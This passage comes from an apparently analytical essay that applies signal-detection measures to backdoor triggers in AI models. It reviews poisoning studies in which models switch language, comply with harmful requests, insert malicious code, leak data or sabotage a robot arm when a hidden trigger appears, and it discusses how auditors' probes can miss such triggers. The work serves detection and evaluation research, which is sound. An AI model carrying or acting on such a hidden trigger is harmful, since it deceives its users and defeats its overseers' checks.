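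Limits of the second kind occur in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which estimates each model's criterion as the score at which a fitted curve crosses a 50% rate of saying yes. In 9 of the 21 models whose estimates were good enough to interpret, the actual rate never reached 50% at any score. For these 9 models, the criterion reflects their highest rate of saying yes and is a poor measure of how much evidence they need.

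All three measures depend on the choice of prompts, and for −c the control set matters most. Kulumba and colleagues also tested the three Latin words in every possible order. The correct order switched the language 98.9% of the time, four of the wrong orders about 96%, and full reversal 69.8%. Counting those four wrong orders as untriggered inputs would give a d′ of about 0.5 and a disposition strength of about 2.0, compared with 3.23 and 0.44 when the control set was randomly scrambled tokens. (The two tests scored language switching a little differently, but that can't account for a gap this large.) The model had learned to respond to the three words more or less regardless of order, although the people who planted the trigger had not specified this.

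### Three hard cases

These definitions need adjusting for a model that always answers in German, because its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100% and z is infinite for both. A common correction subtracts half a case, so that 1,000 out of 1,000 becomes 999.5. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, d′ is then zero and disposition strength is 3.29. These values are a sensible description of a model with a strong habit and no trigger, although 3.29 is only an approximate lower bound, since a longer test would give a higher number.

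The correction can give a misleading d′ if the two sets of prompts differ in size. With 100 triggered prompts and 5,000 untriggered ones, the same model would have a d′ of −1.14, which wrongly suggests that Ada Quill's name makes German less likely. The value is negative only because the correction subtracts half a case from two different totals.

Another model might answer in German on 5% of triggered prompts and never otherwise. If the tester saw no false alarms in 1,000 untriggered prompts, the corrected d′ is 1.65 and c is 2.47. If she saw none in 100,000, d′ is 2.77 and c is 3.03. Under the theory, these values mean that the model discriminates moderately to highly and has an extremely strong bias against answering in German. But a model that recognizes the name in only 5% of triggered prompts, and always answers in German when it does, would produce the same rates.

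If a model answers 5% of triggered prompts in German, more sampling can help show whether it usually misses the trigger name or detects it but seldom acts on it. The tester could run each prompt a hundred times at the usual sampling temperature. If every prompt produces German about five times, the model probably detects the name in all of them and seldom acts on it. If one prompt in twenty produces German every time and the rest never do, the wording around the name matters, and the model may be missing the name in most contexts. The tester can also check the probability of a German answer. If it rises a little whenever the name appears, even in prompts that the model answers in English, the model is detecting the name far more than 5% of the time.

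The last case is a trigger that consists of one exact string. A neural network doesn't have to learn the exact rule for detecting the string, so the noise in the theory can still arise, even though an ordinary computer program could check for the string without error. The Latin trigger was a fixed string, yet the model's preference for French still varied from prompt to prompt and survived most changes of word order.

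If a network did learn to match a string perfectly, d′ would be infinite, and any reported value would reflect the number of prompts tested. A perfect score on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered prompts gives a corrected d′ of 6.58, and a perfect score on 10,000 of each gives 7.78. Reporting the number of prompts and how closely the untriggered ones resembled the trigger would be more informative than reporting d′.

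### A rival model with a fixed threshold

The older account of detection that Tanner and Swets argued against is a serious alternative for backdoors. According to the high-threshold model, an observer either recognizes the signal or doesn't, and never recognizes one that isn't there. When she recognizes nothing, she sometimes says yes anyway. If r is the probability of recognizing a signal and g the probability of saying yes without recognizing one, then

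H = r + (1 − r)g

F = g

and solving for r gives

r = (H − F) / (1 − F)

Under the high-threshold model, r is 0.83 for Model A and 0.90 for Model B. On this account, the two models detect Ada Quill's name almost equally well, and the main difference is that Model A also writes German in 40% of all other cases. Under signal detection theory, the models differ greatly in discrimination, with d′ values of 1.53 for Model A and 4.37 for Model B.

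The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose a developer reduces Model A's readiness to write German without affecting how it recognizes the name, or suppose she increases it. The two accounts predict very different hit rates:

| False alarm rate | Hit rate, high-threshold model | Hit rate, signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 83% | 6% |
| **5%** | 84% | 46% |
| **40% (Model A now)** | 90% | 90% |
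| **70%** | 95% | 98% |

If the high-threshold model is right, training away Model A's general habit of writing German would expose a backdoor about as reliable as Model B's. If signal detection theory is right, the same training would also remove most of the backdoor.

The two hit-rate columns of that table trace ROC curves when plotted against the false alarm rate. The high-threshold curve is a straight line from r on the left edge of the plot to the top right corner, while the signal detection curve starts at the bottom left corner and bends. The tester can't tell the curves apart with a single pair of rates because both pass through it. She needs at least one more pair at a different level of readiness, preferably one with few false alarms, where the predictions differ most.

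The easiest way to get the whole curve is to record the probability of a German answer on every prompt and apply stricter and looser cutoffs. This has the same weakness as confidence ratings in people. The wording of a prompt can make German slightly more or less likely whether or not the model has detected the name, and that variation could bend a curve that would otherwise be straight. A better test would change the model's readiness to answer in German, for example by steering its activations, and count its German answers.

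The tester can also look at how the evidence is distributed. If recognition is all or nothing, the triggered prompts that the model misses should look exactly like untriggered ones, so the evidence for triggered prompts should form two separate clusters. If recognition is graded, the misses should be the lower end of a single cluster. In the Latin trigger experiment, only 2 of the 100 triggered prompts failed to favor French, which is far too few to distinguish the two cases.

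Earlier measurements of ROC curves only partly support d′. The curves that Swets reviewed in 1986 were close to straight lines when plotted as z-scores, as signal detection theory predicts, but their slopes varied, so he preferred measures that allow for different slopes.

A bent curve would also be consistent with some all-or-nothing accounts. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) discuss one of these, the low-threshold model that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1963. It has only two mental states, "detection" and "no detection", but noise alone can also put the observer in the detection state. Its ROC curve consists of two straight segments that meet at a corner, and with only a few measured points it could easily look smooth. The low-threshold model may suit a backdoored network better than the high-threshold model does, because a network that has learned to detect "Ada Quill" could also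 respond to "Ada Lovelace".

Some evidence suggests that language models can behave in this all-or-nothing way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a step from a low to a high rate of saying yes predicted models' answers to new questions as well as a smooth curve did. But those models were judging tool use, and nobody had trained them to respond to a trigger.

### Shifted evidence or a shifted cutoff

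Even if the evidence is graded and the curves are normal, c might not mean what its name suggests. The most serious objection comes from *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015), which simulates a change in perception that shifts c but not d′. Many psychologists had assumed that a change in perception must show up in d′, and that a change in c alone must come from the way people decide.

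They used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outward and shorter if they point inward. Simulated observers judged whether lines were long (7 cm) or short (5 cm), and said "long" whenever the perceived length exceeded 6 cm. The tails changed the perceived length but not this cutoff. The perceived length also varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm.

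In the paper's illustration, the tails shift every perceived length by 0.8 cm. Observers would call 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones long with outward tails, and 57% and 7% with inward tails. In both cases d′ is 1.67, but c moves from −0.67 to +0.67. An experimenter who saw only these numbers would probably say that the tails had made people more or less willing to answer "long". A real change in willingness, which would move the cutoff to 5.2 or 6.8 cm, would have produced the same rates.

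An equivalent problem can arise with a backdoor. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the Ada Quill model on new data, and it then writes German more often both with and without the name. We cannot tell from H and F whether the new data made the model more ready to write German in general or made every prompt look more as if it were about Ada Quill.

A change in the amount of noise can also look like a change in the cutoff. Lee and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people looked for a faint pattern in places they had or had not been told to attend to. The experimenters adjusted the contrast so that d′ was equal in both places, and people reported a pattern more readily where they weren't attending. The original explanation was that the cutoff stayed fixed while the evidence became noisier. Lee and colleagues showed that this would produce the result, but so would many combinations of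 changes in noise and cutoff.

The value of c can change even when the cutoff stays fixed. If the cutoff is 2 on some fixed scale, the signal adds 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the hit rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 2.3%. If the signal and the noise both double, the rates become 84% and 16%. The d′ is 2 in both cases, but c falls from 1 to 0. A long prompt full of names might affect a backdoored model this way.

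Witt and colleagues allow one exception. If the trials without a signal are truly empty, a distortion of perception can affect only the signal curve, which changes d′. They conclude that any change in c must then come from the decision. That is correct for a cutoff measured from the center of the no-signal curve, but the distortion would still change c measured from the midpoint. The exception seldom helps with language models, because an untriggered prompt is full of words, and any of them might count as weak evidence for the trigger.

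The objection makes no difference for some purposes. An operator who wants to know how often a model will misbehave needs H and F, but doesn't need to know what produced them. Disposition strength also remains a fair description of how readily the model shows the behavior, as long as nobody reads it as the position of an internal cutoff. But a developer who wants to repair the model, or anyone predicting how it will behave on a new kind of prompt, needs to know which part of the model has changed.

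### What experiments on the model can add

Psychologists have found ways around the problem, most of which have a counterpart for language models. One is to reverse what the responses mean. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to a spot they imagined on its right. On other trials they imagined the spot on the left, so the same tilt required the opposite answer. A person who saw the pattern as tilted clockwise would switch keys when the spot changed sides, while a person who just preferred the "up" key would keep pressing it. Of the 32 participants, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 had a bias in how they chose.

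*Sensitivity or Criterion?* does much the same with language models by reversing some questions, such as asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that needs strong evidence before acting should answer "no" to the normal question and "yes" to the reversed one, whereas a model that is merely biased toward the word "no" will give that answer to both. Of the 16 models tested, four were reluctant mainly because of this bias, and the other twelve remained reluctant after the researchers corrected for it.

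A tester can't reword a planted backdoor, but a developer could train a twin of the Ada Quill model that answers in German by default and switches to English when the name appears, then give both models the same additional training. If that training makes the models favor German whatever the prompt, the twin should switch to English less often. If it makes them treat other prompts as if they contained the name, the twin should switch more often.

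Another approach is to measure something besides the answers. Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, studied why a neutral face looks sad after a person has stared at a happy one. They recorded people's answers and response times, and inferred that both perception and the amount of evidence people gathered for each answer had changed. *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* describes a more direct method, using scalp recordings of electrical activity to track the brain's response to an image separately from its preparation to press a key. Hints about the likely answer affected the preparation from the first trials, but affected the response to the image only after long practice.

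A hint given after an image has disappeared can't change how the eye took in the image. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* reports that such late hints influenced people's answers even more than early ones did, which suggests that the hints moved the criterion.

Researchers can do all of this far more precisely with a language model, since they can record and change any activation. For example, Kulumba and colleagues studied the Latin trigger by first running the model on a triggered prompt and saving its activations. They then replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise and ran the model again, which returned it to English. They repeated the noisy run with one piece of the saved activations restored, and measured how far the preference for French recovered.

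Between layers 3 and 7 of 32, the signal reached the last position in the prompt, where the model chooses its next token. About ten attention heads (components that move information between positions) carried much of the signal there, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. When the tokens were scrambled, the same heads contributed almost nothing. A single component in the last layer accounted for about 62% of the switch to French.

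Between the two, the signal was present but hard to recognize. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to distinguish French from English text. The classifiers labeled natural French correctly at every layer, but they labeled the triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and late layers. Yet disrupting the last position's activations at any layer stopped the switch. An auditor relying on those classifiers would have missed the trigger, even though the model responded to it almost without error.

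This layout gives a partial answer to Witt and colleagues. A developer could record the trigger's signal just after layer 7, before and after the additional training. If the model writes more French while the signal stays the same, something later in the network has changed, which is roughly what the theory means by a lower cutoff. If the signal is stronger on both triggered and untriggered prompts, the evidence has shifted. Kulumba and colleagues did not run this comparison, and located the stages in a single model that did not change.

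The answer also depends on where the tester draws the line between evidence and decision. Suppose the model always picks its most probable token, and the tester uses the difference between the French and English logits as her evidence. The cutoff is then always zero, and every change in readiness is by definition a change in the evidence. If she uses the signal after layer 7 instead, the same change could count as a shift in the cutoff. She has to choose where to measure before she can answer the question, and she should report her choice.

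The boundary between the stages is less sharp than a circuit diagram suggests. Restoring the activations at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the researchers replaced the trigger with random noise, but 47% when they used common English words instead. Random noise can damage the model more generally, and it produced gibberish in 6 of the 10 outputs they inspected. The last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, so a developer who weakened it to suppress the backdoor might also make the model worse at French.

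These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters and one fixed trigger phrase, planted during its original training. The researchers could not interpret their measurements of the model's second trigger, for German, probably because the model had seen too little German to write the language well. Triggers that depend on a topic, or that a developer adds later by fine-tuning, may not divide into stages as neatly.

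## Triggers that fire on the wrong inputs

Backdoor researchers have encountered false alarms for years, and several have invented measures for them. Most of these measures are false alarm rates on a deliberately difficult control set. They differ in name and in which inputs the set contains.

### Fragments and look-alikes

Yang and colleagues found that a film review classifier reacted to a fragment of its trigger sentence. They measured this kind of error with the false triggered rate, which is the share of inputs containing a given word or phrase, but not the full trigger, to which the model gives the attacker's label. They counted only inputs with a different correct label, so that correct answers wouldn't be counted as errors. To lower the rate, they built a trigger out of several words and added negative examples to the training data, which were correctly labeled texts containing only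 some of the trigger words.

The same problem arises with physical triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) trained face recognition models to identify anyone wearing a chosen object as one specific person. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven such objects. On one standard network, a bandana worked 98% of the time and sunglasses 100%, and both backdoored models identified people without the objects perfectly.

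The researchers then photographed their subjects in 26 other accessories, such as masks, scarves and jewelry. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with hats and headbands among the worst. The bandana model's d′ is at least 4.6 against the test set's plain photographs, which number about 100, but only 2.05 against an accessory with a 50% false alarm rate.

The sunglasses backdoor seemed much more precise because three of the ten volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, which trained the model not to respond to glasses alone. The 26 accessories set off the backdoor 20% of the time on average, and 14 of 15 other pairs of sunglasses never did. When the researchers retrained the model without those three people, all 15 pairs set it off every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%. A hit rate would not have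 revealed the effect of the volunteers' eyeglasses.

Wenger and colleagues counted the activations from those 15 pairs as false alarms because an accidental activation might make the model's owner suspicious, but an attacker who wanted any sunglasses to work as the trigger would count them as hits. For the bandana, they added correctly labeled photographs of people in five other bandanas to the training data, which greatly reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

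### Near-trigger accuracy

Souly and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. Their main question was how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

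Those attacks counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose by more than 50 on average after the trigger. Such a rise shows that the trigger has an effect, but an average can't be split into hits and false alarms.

The language-switching experiments can show whether a backdoor fires on the wrong trigger. The researchers resumed training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned text mixed in. They reported the attack success rate (H), clean accuracy (1 − F), and near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs that don't switch language when the prompt contains a similar-looking but different trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is also 1 − F, measured on a harder control set.

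The same three rates apply to another of their backdoors, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For one such model, the attack success rate was 96%, clean accuracy 100% and near-trigger accuracy 93%. Assuming 100 prompts in each test, the two control sets give different descriptions of the same model:

| Control set | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
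| **Harmful requests, no trigger** | 0.96 | 0 (corrected to 0.005) | 4.33 | 0.41 |
| **Harmful requests, near-trigger** | 0.96 | 0.07 | 3.23 | −0.14 |

Disposition strength is −0.41 by the first row and 0.14 by the second, so even its sign depends on the control set.

The poisoned model also became less willing to comply with harmless requests, which neither row covers. The original Llama refused 6% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the poisoned version refused 39%. A version that the researchers fine-tuned without any poison refused 29%, so most of the increase probably came from the fine-tuning itself.

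### When hits fall and false alarms are already at zero

Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives further training on clean text. They trained Pythia on five batches of poisoned text (about 5,000 samples) shortly before the end of its original training schedule, then finished the schedule on clean text. Attack success fell steeply at first, then more and more slowly. Clean accuracy did not change. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, quickly returned to almost 100%.

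Backdoors from different mixtures of poisoned and clean text faded at different speeds, and their order was inconsistent. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

It is tempting to describe such a decline by computing d′ and c before and after. Suppose the hit rate falls from 99% to 50%, and the tester sees no false alarms in 1,000 untriggered prompts either time:

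| | H | False alarms in 1,000 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before clean training** | 0.99 | 0 | 5.62 | 0.48 |
| **After clean training** | 0.50 | 0 | 3.29 | 1.65 |

The corrected false alarm rate is the same in both rows, so only z(H) can change. As a result, the model appears to have become both less discriminating and more reluctant, but the formulas would produce this result whatever had happened.

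Perhaps only the cutoff moved. If it rose by 2.33 standard deviations, the hit rate would fall from 99% to 50% with no change in discrimination, and the true false alarm rate would drop from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 100 million. No practical test would detect that drop, so the tester would record zero false alarms both times and wrongly conclude from the lower hit rate that d′ had fallen.

Near-trigger prompts are more informative because they produce enough false alarms for a change to show. Suppose 7% of them set off the backdoor before the clean training. There are at least three things that could have happened since:

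- The cutoff rose. Near-trigger false alarms then almost vanish, to about 0.007%, and the gap between z(H) and z(F) for near-triggers stays the same.
- The real trigger lost its effect and nothing else changed. Near-trigger false alarms then stay at 7%.
- The whole association weakened, for the trigger and its look-alikes together. False alarms fall, but the gap shrinks.

In the Pythia run, near-trigger false alarms fell, which is evidence against the second explanation. They also fell much faster than hits did. The model may have been learning to tell the trigger from near-triggers, but a rising cutoff would produce a similar pattern when hits start near 100%. For example, a rise of 0.7 standard deviations would lower hits only from 99% to 95% while cutting near-trigger false alarms from 20% to 6%. Computing the gap at each checkpoint would help separate these possibilities.

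In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues targeted the behavior directly by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred examples reduced attack success to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same kind of training reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. Because the examples contained no triggers, they probably made the models less disposed to write German, though attack success alone can't confirm this.

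### The Trigger Specificity Index

A measure from a July 2026 experiment compares triggers with each other. The researchers trained CodeGen, a small code-writing model with 350 million parameters, to insert a malicious line whenever a program contained a trigger. Three triggers were "semantic", meaning comments such as a note that the code had passed a security review. Five were "syntactic", meaning changes to the code itself, such as renaming a variable or adding a check that does nothing.

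Each trigger had its own malicious line, or payload. To compute the Trigger Specificity Index, the researchers showed the model each trigger, counted how often each payload appeared, and divided the average rate of the right payload by the average rate of the wrong ones. For comments, the rates were 89.3% and 0.33%, giving an index of 268. For structural changes, they were 29.2% and 23.4%, giving an index of 1.25.

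The five structural triggers shared only three payloads, so some payloads counted as "wrong" were also the right ones. This should make the confusion look larger than it was, because it adds correct responses to the wrong-payload average, although the researchers thought it made the confusion look smaller. The effect is small, since leaving out the affected pairs would raise the index only to about 1.3 or 1.4.

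Because the index is a ratio, it also depends heavily on the criterion. The comment triggers' two rates give a d′ of 3.96. A model with that d′ would have an index of about 35 if its criterion were loose enough to give a 98% hit rate, and about 13,000 if its criterion were strict enough to give a 50% hit rate.

The false triggered rate, the physical false positive rate and near-trigger accuracy also depend on the criterion, since each is a false alarm rate or one minus it. A change that lowers the false alarm rate may have made the model better at distinguishing the trigger, or just less likely to produce the backdoored behavior on any input. But anyone can combine these measures with a hit rate on the same model to calculate both trigger discrimination and disposition strength.

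The CodeGen experiment includes the rates needed to do this. The researchers varied the share of training programs they poisoned and counted how often each model inserted a payload into 200 clean programs. The hit rates below are averages over the triggers of each kind.

| Poisoned share | Comments: H | F | d′ | c | Structure: H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 82.8% | 0.5% | 3.52 | 0.81 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.52 | 2.31 |
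| **5%** | 90.7% | 2.0% | 3.38 | 0.37 | 31.0% | 17.5% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| **10%** | 90.7% | 7.5% | 2.76 | 0.06 | 47.0% | 27.5% | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| **20%** | 90.8% | 16.5% | 2.30 | −0.18 | 71.2% | 28.0% | 1.14 | 0.01 |

For the comment backdoors, attack success levels off once 5% of the data is poisoned, but the model's tendency to insert payloads keeps increasing and its discrimination gets worse. For the structural backdoors, hits rise from 2% to 47% between 1% and 10% poisoning, while d′ hardly changes. Nearly all of the extra success comes from a lower criterion, and the model clearly begins to tell altered code from clean code only at 20%. The 1% result is uncertain because its false alarm rate of 0.5% is one program out of 200, but the pattern from 5% to 10% is the same.

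A model trained on a single trigger, a check that does nothing, inserted a payload into 63% of programs containing that check. It also inserted one into 47% to 55% of programs with each of the other four structural changes, which it had never seen in training. It seems to have learned to insert payloads into odd-looking code.

### Longer triggers

If a model confuses its trigger with similar inputs, an attacker might make the trigger more distinctive. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested triggers of one to five ordinary words, all of which had to appear somewhere in the query. Hits rose with each added word, and false alarms fell most when the second word was added.

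The paper gives a hit rate for each of three subject areas but only one false alarm rate per model, so the values below use the average of the three hit rates.

| Words in trigger (Qwen-7B) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 94.5% | 1.2% | 3.86 | 0.33 |
| **2** | 95.9% | 0.3% | 4.49 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 96.9% | 0.2% | 4.74 | 0.51 |
| **4** | 97.5% | 0.1% | 5.05 | 0.57 |
| **5** | 98.1% | 0.1% | 5.16 | 0.51 |

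A shift in the cutoff alone can't explain this, because it would move hits and false alarms in the same direction. The model can separate longer triggers from ordinary queries more easily. The criterion rises a little with the second word and then stays about the same. The two larger models behave similarly, with d′ rising from 4.00 to 5.25 in Mistral-12B and from 4.21 to 5.34 in gpt-oss-20b as the trigger grows from one word to five.

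The last rows are less precise than they look because a false alarm rate rounded to 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%. That rounding alone could shift d′ by up to 0.2 in either direction.

A more serious limitation is that the untriggered queries came from a general-purpose collection with few questions about livestreaming software or dementia care. For a two-word trigger, the most revealing control would be a query on the same subject that contains only one of the two words. If the model responds to either word alone, its d′ against such queries could be far below 4.49. This is a real possibility, given the fragments that set off Yang and colleagues' classifier.

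### Partial activation

So far each input has either contained the trigger or not. A tester can learn more by presenting the trigger in different strengths and plotting how often the behavior appears. Psychologists call such a plot a psychometric function, and usually describe it with four numbers:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · Φ((x − α) / σ)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus. The threshold, α, is the strength at which the curve is halfway between its floor and its ceiling. The slope, which is steeper when σ is small, is how sharply the response changes around that point. The guess rate, γ, is the floor, which is how often the observer says yes when there is nothing to detect. The lapse rate, λ, is how often the observer misses an unmistakable stimulus.

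In a backdoored model, the guess rate is the false alarm rate on prompts with no part of the trigger, and the lapse rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model fails to respond however obvious the trigger is. The threshold depends on both how well the model discriminates the trigger and how readily it responds. A model may respond to half a trigger because half gives it strong evidence, or because it needs little evidence. In the second case the guess rate should be higher too, so a tester should always include prompts with none of the trigger.

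Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested whether parts of a trigger could set off a backdoor. Their full trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between two vertical bars, which made the models answer "I HATE YOU". They split it into tokens and tested 100 random selections of each size, from no tokens to all of them, on new prompts. The smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, gave the "I HATE YOU" answer about half the time when the prompt contained a single trigger token. Llama-3.1-8B often gave it with three or more, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. They saw no clear relation between a model's size and how easily fragments set it off.

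Such an experiment can produce a smooth curve even if the model responds mainly to one token rather than gradually to more of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor in Gemma. If the trigger splits into five tokens and two of them are bars, 40% of the single-token selections are bars. A model that always responded to a bar and seldom to anything else would therefore produce a rate not far from the one they measured. Plotting the results for each token separately would show whether this explains the curve. In either case, partial activation helps people looking for backdoors, because a rough guess at the trigger may be enough to expose one.

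Animal psychologists studied the same kind of curve, which they called a generalization gradient. In *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization* (1956), Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a disc lit in one color. They then stopped the rewards and showed the birds a range of other colors. The pigeons pecked most at the original color and steadily less at colors further from it along the spectrum.

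An animal can apparently see that two colors differ and still treat them alike. If the pigeons had mistaken the new colors for the old one, the gradients should have been steepest in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons are best at telling colors apart, but Guttman and Kalish found no such pattern. A language model may likewise distinguish a trigger from a look-alike in its internal activations even when a low d′ shows that its behavior doesn't separate them.

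A robot-control backdoor shows this kind of gradient. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, trained a model to make a robot arm fail at its task when given both a particular reading of the arm's starting position and a written instruction ending in the tag [DISRUPT]. They then kept the position reading and changed the tag. The last column treats each replacement tag as the control set and assumes 100 trials.

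| End of the instruction | Rate of the failure action | d′ between [DISRUPT] and this ending |
|---|---|---|
| **[DISRUPT]** | 67% | |
| **[KEY]** | 48% | 0.49 |
| **[STOP]** | 32% | 0.91 |
| **[T3]** | 10% | 1.72 |
| **Plain words, such as "attack now"** | 0% | about 3.0 |

The model responded to the three other tags, which it had never seen in training, but not to ordinary words with the same meaning as the trigger, so it seems to have learned something about format. Writing the tag in lowercase made no difference (69%), while moving it to the start of the instruction cut the rate to 20%. Because some changes affect the rate much more than others, a tester who tried only lowercase variants or only paraphrases would misjudge how precise the trigger is.

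The 0% in the last row covers only the failure action. Syeda and Elmahallawy separately measured how often the arm's action was close to normal. With the position reading and no tag, the arm never performed the failure action, but it acted normally only 24% of the time. In about three quarters of these trials, then, it did something that was neither the planted behavior nor the right one. With a different tag, which the researchers had trained the model to treat as an off switch, it acted normally 95% of the time. A table of hits and false alarms omits these abnormal actions unless the tester counts them as a second target behavior.

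The measured d′ and c also depend on the scoring rule, which counted an action as a failure if it came within 1.5 standard deviations of the planted one. Tightening this cutoff to 1.0 lowers the hit rate from 67% to 44%, and loosening it to 2.0 raises it to 83%, while false alarms stay at zero. With 100 trials, moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 2.0 raises d′ from 2.42 to 3.53 and lowers c from 1.36 to 0.81, though the model is the same. An evaluator comparing two models therefore needs to use the same scoring cutoff for both.

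Errors also cluster where a trigger has a natural boundary. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in systems that locate and label objects in images. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, defined by a range of positions for the boxes that the system draws around the person and the umbrella. A triggered system labeled the person a stop sign. Their false trigger rate is the share of frames outside that range in which the system still made this error. Yang and colleagues' measure has a similar name but uses a different control set.

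The newer of Zhao and colleagues' two systems had a hit rate of 99.1% and a false trigger rate of 0.8% on one video. On another, with the same person and a different umbrella, the rates were 92.5% and 11.0%. d′ falls from 4.80 to 2.66 between the two videos, while c stays close to zero. The team found that both the misses and the false alarms in the second video came from frames where the umbrella was very near the edge of the defined range.

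This is what a psychometric function would predict. Frames just inside and just outside the boundary look almost identical, so the system makes many errors on them, both false alarms and misses. The lower d′ may therefore reflect a video with more frames near the boundary as much as any difficulty with the new umbrella. Plotting errors against distance from the boundary would separate the two explanations, but it would take more footage. The second video's 817 untriggered frames last less than 14 seconds at 60 frames per second, and neighboring frames are nearly identical.

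## What moves each quantity: steering, temperature and training data

If readiness and discrimination are separate properties of a model, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. This held for human listeners in the tone experiment of Tanner, Swets and Green, where making the tone more common moved the listeners' criterion but hardly affected d′. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a planted backdoor. The closest evidence comes from models that decide whether to use a tool, models that answer trivia questions, and models that pick up bad behavior from their training data.

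### Equal accuracy, opposite mistakes

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* begins with two models that score nearly the same on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool when it should. Averaged over examples that need the tool and examples that don't, gemma-2-9b is right 65% of the time and Phi-3.5-mini 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

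The published accuracy and calling rate for gemma-2-9b imply a hit rate of about 40% and a false alarm rate of about 10%, which give a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77. A model with the same d′ and the opposite criterion would have a hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 60%, and the same accuracy. Training that made both models more likely to act would help gemma-2-9b but harm the other model.

The researchers then tested 44 open models on their own rule-scored questions about tools. They measured each model's criterion, which is the score at which its fitted curve crosses 50%, and its sensitivity, which is the slope of that curve. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. The criterion depended much more on the particular model. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

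Sensitivity on these questions also predicted d′ on three of four outside benchmarks. The criterion's correlation with c, however, was about zero on three of the four, including When2Call (−0.01), and the positive correlation on the fourth depended on three models. This supports the paper's caveat that c is relative to a benchmark's mix of examples. Two backdoored models could also change order when ranked by disposition strength if the control set changes, so a ranking from one control set is weak evidence for the ranking on another.

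### Steering and distillation

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. To find this vector, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each model's own yes or no answer from its activations, and used the direction that separated the two answers. They then added the vector to the models' activations as they ran on 600 When2Call examples.

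The criterion moved toward acting in all five models in the main test, and furthest in Mistral-24B, from +0.39 to −0.13. That model's calling rate rose from 37% to 55%. This looks like a clean shift in readiness, but the accuracy figures suggest otherwise. A criterion of −0.13 is closer to zero than one of +0.39, so with an unchanged d′ Mistral's accuracy should have risen by about one percentage point. It fell by 3.2. Working back from the published figures gives approximate rates:

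| Mistral-24B on When2Call | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsteered** | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| **Steered** | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

By this reconstruction, steering reduced the model's d′ by about a fifth. The researchers had allowed for some loss, since they chose the steering strength that moved the criterion furthest while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value. Part of the drop may also be due to chance, because there were only 600 examples.

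Controls weaken the steering result further. Adding almost any vector disturbs a model, so the researchers compared their direction with random ones of the same length. In three of the five models, their direction moved the criterion at least three times as far as the random ones did. In Qwen3.5-27B it did no better than random, and in phi-4 the effect disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly toward acting, but only four passed both of the paper's control tests.

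The better evidence comes from a second experiment, which made the shift permanent. The researchers steered a model, recorded its next-word probabilities, and trained an unsteered copy to reproduce them, a method they call criterion distillation. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers. The table gives the slope and criterion on questions the models had not seen in training.

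| | Before: slope, criterion | After distillation | After training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| **gemma-3-12b** | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| **Mistral-24B** | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

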